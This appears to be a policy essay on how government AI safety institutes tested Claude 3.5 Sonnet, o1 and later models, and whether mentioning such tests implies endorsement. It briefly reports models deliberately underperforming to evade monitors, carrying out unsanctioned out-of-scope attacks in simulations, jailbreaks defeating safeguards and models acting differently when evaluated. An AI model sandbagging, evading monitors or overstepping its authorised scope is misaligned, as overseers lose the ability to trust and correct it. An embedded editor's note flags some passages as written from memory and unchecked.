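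According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed largely as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography, the part of hacking that deals with breaking codes, where it did better. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model could. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cyber tests, partly by reading records of what the models had done. But the published report includes very little of what they thought of o1, so readers must rely mostly on the scores.

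The biology tests improved on those in the first report. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options, so the US institute rewrote some of the DNA and protein questions to require a written answer. Most models, including o1, scored lower on these versions. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, though, so the lower scores may understate what it could do. The institute also found that o1 matched the human experts on the cloning questions when it was asked each one 20 times and its most common answer was used. The institute concluded that it was still uncertain how these abilities would translate into real-world risks.

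The o1 report has no section on safeguards, and neither the technical document nor the summary explains why. One possible reason is that the model was unfinished, because there is little point in measuring how well safeguards hold if the company has not yet installed all of them. But the institutes do not say this, and they may also have been short of time, since they had a "limited period of access."

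The institutes published no tests of o1's safeguards, so the public had only the developer's results. OpenAI (2024), in the system card for o1, reported its own jailbreak tests and called the o1 models its "most robust models to date." That may well have been true, but the public had no government result to compare with the claim. A month earlier, the institutes had reported weak safeguards in a competitor's product, Sonnet. Anyone who read both joint reports might have concluded that o1's safeguards were better, because only the Sonnet report had bad news about safeguards.

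The o1 report also gives two different results for o1 on the UK institute's apprentice tasks. The figure is 46% at the start of the cyber section, level with the best comparison model, and 36% later in the report and in the web summary, ten points behind. The lower figure is probably the intended one because it appears more often, but the later passage also mentions 13 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. The discrepancy makes no important difference to the assessment of o1's abilities, though it suggests that the testers were working in a hurry.

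Comparing scores across the two reports is risky. The institutes retested the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model for o1, and its scores moved considerably in a month. On MLAgentBench it fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version of Sonnet, which had not changed, fell from 46% to 30%. On the UK institute's apprentice tasks, the upgraded Sonnet rose from 36% to 46%. Between the reports, the US institute had raised the limit on messages and doubled the number of attempts, and the UK institute had gone from counting 14 apprentice tasks to 13. Many of the gaps between models in either report are no bigger than these shifts.

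### What the institutes said the results could not show

The institutes open both technical documents with a disclaimer that the results should not be taken as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release." They call the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and say that judging the risks would require information they had not gathered. They also write that their comparison between models is "not intended as an endorsement of any system's capabilities."

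The US institute, whose current web page has no such warning, signed this disclaimer too.

The disclaimer is easy to miss, however, because it does not appear in the web summaries, and few customers will have opened the document that contains it. The NIST summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests both call the findings preliminary, and the Sonnet summary adds that the safeguard results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks." A scientist reads "preliminary" as a serious warning, but a customer could take it to mean that the model has passed so far and that some details remain to be settled, a reading that the disclaimer would rule out.

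### What could a reader have known on launch day?

Neither report gives the dates of the tests. Both say only that the tests took place during a limited period before release, so readers cannot tell whether the testers had days or weeks.

| Model | Test period | Launch | Report | Days between launch and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before launch, dates undisclosed | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
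| o1 | Before launch, dates undisclosed | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |

One passage in the Sonnet report gives the release date as 10 October. This looks like a mistake, because the report's introduction gives 22 October, which is also the date in the model's official name.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement on 22 October that both governments' institutes had tested the new Sonnet before its release. The announcement's technical companion, the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, also mentioned the testing. Neither institute had published a result by then. In December, OpenAI disclosed in o1's system card that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that the card did not include their evaluations.

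The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before the launch, so the companies knew more than their customers did. Anthropic had at least a first account of the tests when it released Sonnet, while the public waited four weeks to read that the safeguards had failed against most of the jailbreak attempts. Readers who followed the research might have guessed this from earlier studies that found similar weaknesses in other models, but the announcement that two governments had tested Sonnet would not have helped them.

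Press coverage could make the testing sound reassuring even though the results were missing. TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* reported in a single sentence that the two institutes had tested the model and that it "remains at AI Safety Level 2," meaning that it needed no stricter safety measures than it already had. These levels are Anthropic's own scale, and the institutes do not assign them. The article didn't attribute the rating to the institutes, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result of the government test. This is a small example of how an endorsement can be implied without anyone saying anything false.

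One reason to publish after launch is that testers who finish shortly beforehand need time to check and write up their results. The errors in the o1 report suggest that the institutes could have used more time. Another reason is the usual concern about helping attackers. These are reasons to delay a full technical report, but they don't explain why the institutes could not have published a few sentences on launch day saying that they had tested the model but not approved it, and that its safeguards could be bypassed.

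### Were the Sonnet results a warning?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the Sonnet report alarming and said the results on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings." The model could match or beat human experts at some work with DNA and protein sequences, which might help somebody engineer a dangerous pathogen, and its safeguards failed against jailbreaks that anyone could find online. The group argued that in any other industry, a major product that failed key safety tests would be recalled, and the company would have to delay its next version and invest more in safety. It added that Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors, so other companies' models might be worse.

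The group's position on safeguards is well supported. Both institutes found the same weakness in partly overlapping tests, and both expected users with more time to get past the safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had.

The argument about biology is weaker. Sonnet beat the experts on one of five sets of questions, by a small margin, and did worse on three. The questions were multiple choice, and the o1 report soon showed that models tend to do worse on some of the same questions when they have to write the answer themselves. The published tests also didn't include any work in a real laboratory. The results don't rule out that Sonnet could help a bad actor, but they are far from sufficient to show that it could.

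The comparison with a product recall also assumes that the model failed a safety test, but the institutes had set no pass mark for safeguards or for anything else. They also noted that the weakness was consistent with what researchers had found in other public models, so recalling Sonnet would have sent its users to products with similar flaws. A flaw shared by a whole industry is a better argument for a common standard than for a recall of one product, and the group's actual demand was closer to this. It used the bad results to argue that Congress should formally authorise the US institute and empower it to continue its research and support the development of safety standards.

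The Sonnet report can hardly be called a stated approval, because it includes a disclaimer and describes safeguards that failed.

But the report can counter a false impression only among people who know what is in it. For four weeks only the institutes and the company did, although it was public that the testing had taken place. Anyone who took the institutes' silence at launch to mean they had found nothing serious was wrong.

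The o1 report is more useful to a company looking for reassurance, even though it carries the same disclaimer. It reports no safeguard failures, and its main finding is that o1 was about as capable as models already on sale. That is reassuring if those models were safe enough, but one of them was the upgraded Sonnet, whose safeguards the same institutes had described as unreliable a month before.

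## How do developers use the fact of having been tested?

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the UK institute had tested the model. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move" and understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute planned to publish some of its results later, so on launch day customers could learn about the test only from Anthropic.

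A developer can disclose that a test took place, report what the testers found, or offer the test as a reason to trust the release. Disclosure alone is easy to defend as honest. People who complain of implied endorsement mostly object to using a test as a reason for trust.

### What four launch documents contain

Three of the four documents compared here are from Anthropic: the June 2024 launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*; the October 2024 post on the upgraded model, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*; and the technical companion to the October launch, *Model Card Addendum*. The fourth is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary for GPT-6 Astra. The sample is small, chosen by hand, and includes nothing from Google, so the counts are weak evidence about the industry.

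| Document | Sentences naming an institute | Disclose a test | Report a finding | Give a reason for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launch post, June 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic launch post, October 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic model card addendum, October 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI safety overview, September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical disclosure, Anthropic said in June that "the UK AISI completed tests of 3.5 Sonnet" and that it had shared the results with the US institute. The statement did not include the results.

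The zeros in the last column depend on reading each sentence by itself. Anthropic put the June sentences under the heading "Commitment to safety and privacy." Just before them, it wrote that it had engaged outside experts to test and refine the model's safety mechanisms "as part of our commitment to safety and transparency." In that context, the British test looks like evidence that the company behaves well, and perhaps that the model is safer as a result. If context counts, both June sentences become reasons for trust, making the totals three disclosures and two reasons for trust. The October wording is milder. It presents the testing as part of a "continued effort to partner with external experts," which reflects well on the company but is not a claim about the model.

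A developer's bare disclosure that a model was tested can become a stronger claim when others repeat it. In the October post, Anthropic mentioned the institutes in one paragraph and in the next wrote that it had "also evaluated" the model and still considered its own ASL-2 standard appropriate. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) merged the two paragraphs, saying that Anthropic had worked with the institutes on testing "to ensure Claude 3.5 Sonnet adheres to ASL-2 safety standards." This wording implies that the government tests had a pass mark, but neither institute had set one. The article came out on 7 November, 12 days before the institutes published their finding that jailbreaks mostly defeated the safeguards. Anthropic didn't write the misleading sentence, though it had mentioned the tests next to its own favourable rating.

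The zero for Astra is harder to interpret. The UK institute had tested the model before its release, and Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability on the company's own scale. If a government test is a valuable endorsement, one would expect OpenAI to mention it at a launch that needed so much reassurance. OpenAI instead referred to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" and named no outside tester.

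OpenAI probably didn't leave the institute out to hide unwelcome findings, because it disclosed other results that were at least as awkward. It wrote that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. A reader might still be suspicious because the overview describes Astra as better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope," and later that month the institute published its account of Astra carrying out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

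The overview is also only a summary of a much longer document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The analyst firm Futurum Group's assessment of the model, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, mentions the British finding that Astra would still pursue out-of-scope actions, and describes outside testing as adding "texture rather than reassurance." So the finding reached people who advise buyers, but a customer who read only the overview would have missed it.

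### Do developers repeat the bad findings?

Anthropic's October 2024 addendum on the upgraded Sonnet names the institutes twice, in identical sentences, but gives no result from either, although they had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch. It treats METR, a non-profit that also assessed the model, in the same way. The addendum is otherwise fairly open about weaknesses. It reports that the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of one set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the version it replaced, and that Anthropic's own red team found the model struggled with nuanced requests and with those framed as fiction or role-play.

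US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on 19 November, so the findings were no longer confidential. Anthropic updated its launch post on 3 December to change the price of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did not add the institutes' findings. Companies rarely revise old announcements except to fix a price or a mistake, so the omission is more likely habit than concealment. Someone who opens the post today learns that two governments tested the model, but not how its safeguards performed.

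Developers have sometimes published bad results. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the British testers had found several ways around the model's trained refusals, and that one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI added that it was patching the flaw and that an attacker's attempts would have triggered warnings. OpenAI chose what context to give, but readers could still learn that a government team had broken the safeguards.

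Later system cards give the institutes their own sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has one on the US institute's biology tests, one on its cyber tests, and one on the British institute's cyber tests. None is much longer than a page, whereas the institutes' report on Sonnet ran to more than 40. A developer can disclose a serious fault in a page, but it also decides which results to include. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI," which describes a government test in terms of the company's own safety scale.

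Favourable findings can be vaguer still. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that the model is far from replacing its researchers and adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." The summary doesn't name the tester there, so it may not have been either institute. Readers learn only that the outside testing agreed with the company, so the sentence both reports a finding and uses it as a reason for trust.

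### Which version did the government test?

The results of testing an unfinished model may not apply to the version on sale. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that Anthropic's technical document of June 2024 called the tested model "near-final." Anthropic's launch post, which most customers would have seen, left out that qualifier. OpenAI's card for o1 said that the tested model might differ from the released one but did not identify the version tested.

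The institutes have not always named the tested model more precisely. In the subtitle of its Sonnet summary, NIST called it only "Anthropic's latest model." Model names can remain ambiguous after launch. OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models "may reflect later versions of those models."

A developer could explain the limits of a government test in one sentence of a launch post. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, does this in its abstract. The sentence explains that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests, so the results don't reflect the models in public use.

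Readers would also benefit from knowing whether a test affected the company's decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates, in its contents list, the evaluations behind its capability ratings from "additional informational assessments." If developers sorted government tests the same way, readers could see which ones had influenced the decision.

### Testing in exchange for relief from state laws

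A test can be useful to a developer even if customers never hear of it. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, possibly run by a reworked US institute. Companies that gave the government access and information would get relief from state AI rules, including laws on the security of the most advanced models.

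That August, OpenAI made a similar proposal in a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom. It suggested that the state treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or joined a comparable scheme such as the European Union's code of practice. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed the next month, did not include this provision.

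Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and fines those that don't. If an agreement with the federal institute counted as compliance, it would reduce a developer's costs and legal risk there and in any other state that adopted the same rule. Under the proposals, developers qualified for this relief by taking part, so one whose safeguards failed the institute's tests could qualify as easily as one whose safeguards held.

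OpenAI defends the exchange by arguing that dozens of differing state laws would slow companies down, and that the federal government has knowledge of weapons and foreign threats that states lack. Another argument for it is that the institute cannot compel access, and a company would think harder about withdrawing if it stood to lose legal protection. But the exchange would also have states give up their own rules in return for an evaluation with no pass mark, and it would give legal effect to tests that the institutes themselves describe as partial and preliminary.

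Disclosure can also earn credit less formally. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had made public. The indicators include outside red-teaming and sharing information with government, so mentioning a government test in a launch post could earn a company a point. The average score was 53%. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary commitment can give "the illusion" of significant action by a company that changes nothing, and they want commitments that the public can verify.

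### Rules against implying endorsement

A NIST regulation limits how customers of its calibration and testing services may use the results. The results apply only to the particular item tested, at the time of the test. Customers may not use them to imply that NIST approves or recommends a product or guarantees its future performance. They also may not cite NIST in advertising meant to get people to buy something because of NIST's test results.

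The NIST rule would suit AI testing well, particularly its limit to the item tested, because developers keep changing their models. But NIST wrote it for customers who send in an instrument and pay for a measurement. AI developers work with NIST under agreements whose text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether this rule or a similar one binds them. If one does, Anthropic's October 2024 sentence would probably comply, because it states a fact and claims no approval. A launch post that listed the test among reasons to buy the model would be more likely to break the rule.

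Federal ethics rules also prohibit government employees from using their office to endorse products. These rules restrict what the institute's staff may say about a model, but not how the developer markets it.

The nearest equivalent in Britain is consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bars traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved or endorsed a product. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The British advertising code has a similar rule. Both clearly cover a false claim that the UK institute approved a model, but it is less clear whether they cover a true statement that the institute tested it.

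Under both the British Act and the US Federal Trade Commission's approach to deceptive advertising, a true statement can still break the law if the overall presentation misleads people. A regulator would have to show that customers were likely to take the mention of a test as approval and that this could affect what they bought. No well-known case in either country has raised this question about an AI developer. The US institute would also find it awkward to enforce any rule in its own agreements, because its most obvious penalty would be to stop testing the company's models.

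---

*Note for the editor, to be removed before publication:*

- *No page supplied for this section covers the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's two 2025 proposals, SB 53, or the NIST, ethics, consumer and advertising rules. Those passages come from memory and need checking, as does the statement that there is no well-known enforcement case.*
- *The sample has four documents instead of six to eight, and I had no material on a similar proposal from 2026.*

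## What can a reader infer from "tested by the government"?

Suppose a company launches a model and truthfully says that a government institute tested it first. How much more confident a customer should be that the model is safe depends on what would have happened if it had been unsafe. The launch is good evidence of safety if the tester would have blocked an unsafe model. But if the company would have launched it anyway, without the public hearing about the fault, the customer has learned nothing about how safe the model is.

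### A worked example

In an invented example, 80 of 100 new models are acceptably safe. A customer who knows nothing else about one of them should think it 80% likely to be safe.

In the first case, the tester can block any model that fails. If 80 of 100 models are safe, and the tester passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, then 76 safe models and 4 unsafe ones reach the market. A model on sale is therefore 95% likely to be safe. The tester doesn't need to publish anything, because a customer can tell from the launch that the model passed.

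If the tester has no veto and publishes nothing, and every tested model launches, the customer sees the same thing as before, a model on sale that the government tested. But now all 20 unsafe models are on sale too, so the chance that a given model is safe is still 80%. The testers may be just as good at finding faults, but the customer never learns what they find.

Publishing warnings would help readers a lot. If the tester warns the public about 70% of the unsafe models and mistakenly warns about 5% of the safe ones, 76 safe models and 6 unsafe ones have no warning. A model without a warning is then about 93% likely to be safe, which is nearly as good as with a veto, while a model with one is only 22% likely to be safe.

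A customer might also learn something from a developer's willingness to be tested. If developers submit 90% of 80 safe models but only 60% of 20 unsafe ones, the tester receives 72 safe models and 12 unsafe ones. Submission alone then raises the chance that a model is safe from 80% to about 86%.

| What the customer knows | Safe models that fit | Unsafe models that fit | Chance that the model is safe |
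|---|---|---|---|
| It launched, and the tester had a veto | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| It launched, as every tested model does, and the tester publishes nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| It launched without a warning, and the tester publishes warnings | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| The developer chose to submit it | 72 | 12 | 86% |

All four rows use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The customer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model is safe, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. With a veto, that ratio is 95 to 20, or 4.75, so the odds become 19 to 1. If every model launches and the tester publishes nothing, the customer sees the same evidence whether the model is safe or unsafe, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

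A customer who wrongly assumes that the tester could have vetoed a launch will think there is a 5% chance that the launched model is unsafe. The real chance is 7% if the tester reliably publishes warnings and 20% if it publishes nothing.

A voluntary scheme could be as informative as a veto. If developers submit models and the tester publishes warnings, both at the rates above, a submitted model with no warning is 95% likely to be safe. But the scheme would protect customers less than a veto, because the unsafe models would be on sale and some people would ignore the warnings.

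A customer who reads about a government test on launch day is usually closest to the case where the tester publishes nothing, because the British institute publishes selectively and the American one had stopped publishing by August 2026. The customer probably can't infer much from the developer's choice to submit the model either. Most of the leading American developers have access agreements, so an unsafe model from one of them may be about as likely to reach the testers as a safe one.

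The example leaves out repairs, which defenders of the institutes consider very important. Suppose the testers privately find faults in 14 of the 20 unsafe models, and the developers fix 7 of those models before launch. Then 87% of the tested models are safe, even though nobody has published any findings. So a customer could be right to take some comfort from a test even when the testers have no veto, but only if they have reason to think developers fix the faults that testers find.

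### Do people mistake testing for approval?

Researchers have mostly run experiments on certification labels, which claim that a product met some standard. If the standard is good, it is reasonable to trust a product more because of its label. The experiments can therefore show how much approval reassures people, but not that people confuse testing with approval. If people did confuse the two, the results would suggest how much unearned trust a developer might gain from testing alone.

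The reassurance can be large. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with fictional AI systems, including one called MyJob that decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of it, and others saw no label. All participants then used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the system and their willingness to use it.

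Among 128 people recruited mainly through social media, the label raised willingness to use MyJob by 1.1 points. In the second experiment, with 232 people, it raised willingness by more than two points. The third experiment had a better sample, 846 people chosen through a survey company to represent the British population, and found a rise of about half a point. Trust rose by 0.8 to 1 point. The effect was about the same for a high-stakes system like MyJob as for one that recommends music.

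In the second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues also compared a simple label with one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust by about half a point more than the simple one, although it gave no specific information about how MyJob had done on any of them. If people react to descriptions of government tests in the same way, a launch post that lists the subjects tested could be more reassuring than one that just mentions a test, even if neither gives a result.

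Other studies have found weaker effects or none. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants also wanted verification the most, although they understood verification seals less well than other kinds. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed what citizens thought of government AI projects. Their existing trust in government and in AI predicted their views better.

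One possible explanation for the mixed results is that labels make little difference when people already trust a product or distrust it too much for a label to help. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) sets out this idea, which researchers call the trust tipping point. The design of the experiments may also have affected the results. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label," which might have made it look worse than if they had said nothing about certification.

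The finding of Wischnewski and colleagues matters most here because the institutes belong to governments, which many people don't trust on AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that this doubt is common across age groups and education levels. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Somebody can doubt the government's policies and still trust its scientists, but the same sentence in a launch post may well reassure some Americans but not others.

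A label might also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an academic experiment, describes 644 participants who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who had been told it was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they used it, its actual reliability mattered much more. The figures are second-hand and need some caution, but the pattern makes sense. Experience can correct a wrong impression of how often a system makes mistakes. It helps much less with the risks that the institutes test for, because an ordinary customer will never find out whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

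People also guess when they have no information. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label that graded their trustworthiness. Better grades increased participants' trust in the products and their willingness to use and pay for them. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade, so they apparently didn't take the lack of information as a bad sign. Pfeuffer also cites earlier research in which people wrongly assumed that AI products already had the kinds of safeguards that official guidelines recommend.

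She argues that a simple certificate has a weakness that a graded label avoids. If a product has no certificate, a customer can't tell whether it failed or nobody assessed it. Silence after a government test is similarly ambiguous.

### What do polls show?

Polls on government testing have mostly asked Americans what they want, not what they think already happens. For *AI Toplines* (2026), the American advocacy group AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, telling them that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test advanced models before release. Of these voters, 59% supported testing, 23% opposed it, and the rest were unsure.

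AIPI then asked respondents to choose between a system in which companies could let the government test their models and one in which they would have to submit them for review before release. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. So people seem to care about the difference between voluntary and compulsory testing once someone explains it, but a launch post that just mentions a government test doesn't explain it.

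Other polls show support for government powers and publication requirements that would make a test more informative. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted companies to be required to publish their safety-test results, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a May poll of Republican voters, 81% said the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported similarly broad support for making companies meet independent safety benchmarks.

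*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Some may also have counted government scientists as independent experts, so the gap doesn't necessarily show distrust of the institutes.

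None of these polls included a question about what respondents thought a government test meant. It is plausible that people confuse testing with approval, but nobody knows how common this is. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply by showing people a launch post without the sentence about the test, with it, or with it and a disclaimer, and then asking whether the government had approved the model.

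### What can drug approval tell us?

Drug approval offers some evidence of how people interpret official decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, so patients are right to infer that an approved drug passed its review. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, an interview study of American cancer patients, almost all participants knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several routes to approval. Many thought approval meant that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is roughly right. Others wrongly thought it meant that the drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment.

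Even trained professionals can misunderstand what government approval means. *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a survey of 226 pharmacists in which 91% of those who answered knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But 83% wrongly thought that approval requires results to be statistically significant, clinically significant (large enough to matter to patients), or both. Only 58% knew that an approved drug need not be as effective as others already approved. Fewer than 10% of the pharmacists invited responded. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject, in which case the average pharmacist would know less.

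These studies are only weak evidence that customers misread AI tests. The patients and pharmacists knew that an official had approved the drug but misunderstood what the approval required, whereas AI customers are suspected of believing in an approval that never happened. The studies make that mistake somewhat more plausible, because they show people reading more into an official decision than it means. But AI has no long-established approval system, so some customers may never think of approval at all. Neither study tested whether a disclaimer would correct the misunderstanding, so they don't show whether the warnings in the institutes' technical reports would correct customers who read them.

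### Crash tests inform buyers without a veto

Car crash tests are a better model for the institutes than drug approval. In the US, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve the car before it goes on sale, but can order a recall if it turns out not to meet the standards. Separately, the agency crashes cars into barriers and gives them up to five stars. A car with a poor rating can still be sold as long as it meets the standards.

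Buyers who think a crash test means the government approved the car for sale have misunderstood the system, but they can still learn a lot from it. The agency runs the same tests on different cars, publishes bad ratings as well as good ones, and explains what the stars mean. A manufacturer that advertises its five stars is citing a result, which should impress buyers more than the mere fact that the government crashed its car.

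A car buyer also isn't relying on the rating alone, because even a car with a poor rating has to meet minimum legal requirements for things like seat belts and airbags. Neither institute tests AI models against a minimum standard of this kind.

AI models are harder to test than cars in other ways. Two cars of the same model are nearly identical, but a developer can change an AI model or its safeguards at any time. An AI model may also detect that it is being evaluated and behave better, which a car in a crash test can't do. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests. Their software recognised the tests and reduced pollution only during them, so the published results looked fine for years.

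### What makes a test informative?

The worked example and the crash tests point to four conditions. Customers need to know what the test covered, and the tester must decide beforehand what would count as a bad result, publish the result whether it is good or bad, and do so before launch.

A customer who doesn't know the scope of a test may assume the result covers dangers that nobody examined. Suppose half of the 20 unsafe models in the example are dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover, and the tester is no more likely to issue a warning about these than about a safe model. The chance that a model without a warning is safe then drops from 93% to 86%. Scope also includes the model's version, the state of its safeguards and the time the testers had.

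Selective publication does similar damage. If the tester issues only half of its warnings, chosen at random, the 93% again falls to about 86%. The damage would be worse if the tester withheld the most serious findings, which is quite possible when those are the most useful to attackers. The tester could avoid this by committing to publish a one-line result for every model, without revealing the method of attack.

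The timing of a report matters because many customers decide soon after launch whether to use a model. In the four weeks before the institutes reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, readers could infer nothing from the lack of a warning. A late report is still useful to people who haven't yet chosen a model or are willing to switch.

The British institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, which is the clearest example of why a test needs a criterion. The result is important information about AI in general, and should perhaps lower the 80% that a customer starts with. But it doesn't help anyone choose between models, because a fault found in all of them is no more likely in an unsafe model than in a safe one. If the institute had said in advance that safeguards should withstand a skilled team for, say, 40 hours, a model that lasted six hours would have failed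 and one that lasted 60 would have passed. Setting the figure in advance also stops the tester or the developer from changing it once they know the result.

A fixed criterion gives developers a target, and they may train a model to pass the test without making it safer. It also brings the institute closer to approving models, which the British institute has said it doesn't want to do. If an institute publishes passes and fails, it has little reason to object when a developer advertises a pass.

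Judged against these conditions, the two joint reports of 2024 did fairly well on scope and included unfavorable findings, but they came out after the models had launched and used no pass mark.

### Would graded audits do better?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which independent private organisations would use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade these audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in the conclusions.

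| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with some filters switched off if needed | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least months | Some access to the model's internals, company documents and staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
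| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models, relevant staff and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus inspections of hardware and premises | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The published government tests look like the technical half of an AAL-1 audit. The institutes probed the models for a limited time, but their reports don't cover how the companies make safety decisions.

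The proposal is strongest in how it conveys the scope of testing. Audit reports would follow a standard structure, stating what the auditor examined, at which level, and what they concluded. In a sample AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports finding no evidence of a particular hacking ability in three weeks of testing through an ordinary software connection. A reader can see how limited that finding is, which they can't do from the phrase "tested by the government" alone.

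Results can go out of date even if they are published before launch, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews. At AAL-2 and above, the auditor would check that the model on sale is the one they examined, which would have removed the doubt about "near-final" versions.

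But an audit could be difficult to fit in before launch. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, while some outside testers currently get less than a week with a model before its release. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer that wanted one before every launch would have to slow its releases or let the auditors work alongside its staff during development.

The proposal's publication terms are weaker than the condition requires. The complete report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while auditors and companies "can publish summarized or redacted versions" for everyone else. Companies could also fix problems before the results came out. That is good for safety, but without a commitment to publish something every time, readers still couldn't tell what it meant when nothing was published.

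Auditors would often judge a company against its own safety policies, as well as against regulations and the industry's best practices. A company with undemanding policies could do well on that part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues partly guard against this by letting auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

The levels are also easy to misread. They rate the auditor's confidence, not the model's safety, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The developer could then truthfully advertise that it had undergone a "high assurance" audit. Customers would need to see the conclusion next to the level, or they could mistake the audit for an endorsement, as they can with government tests.

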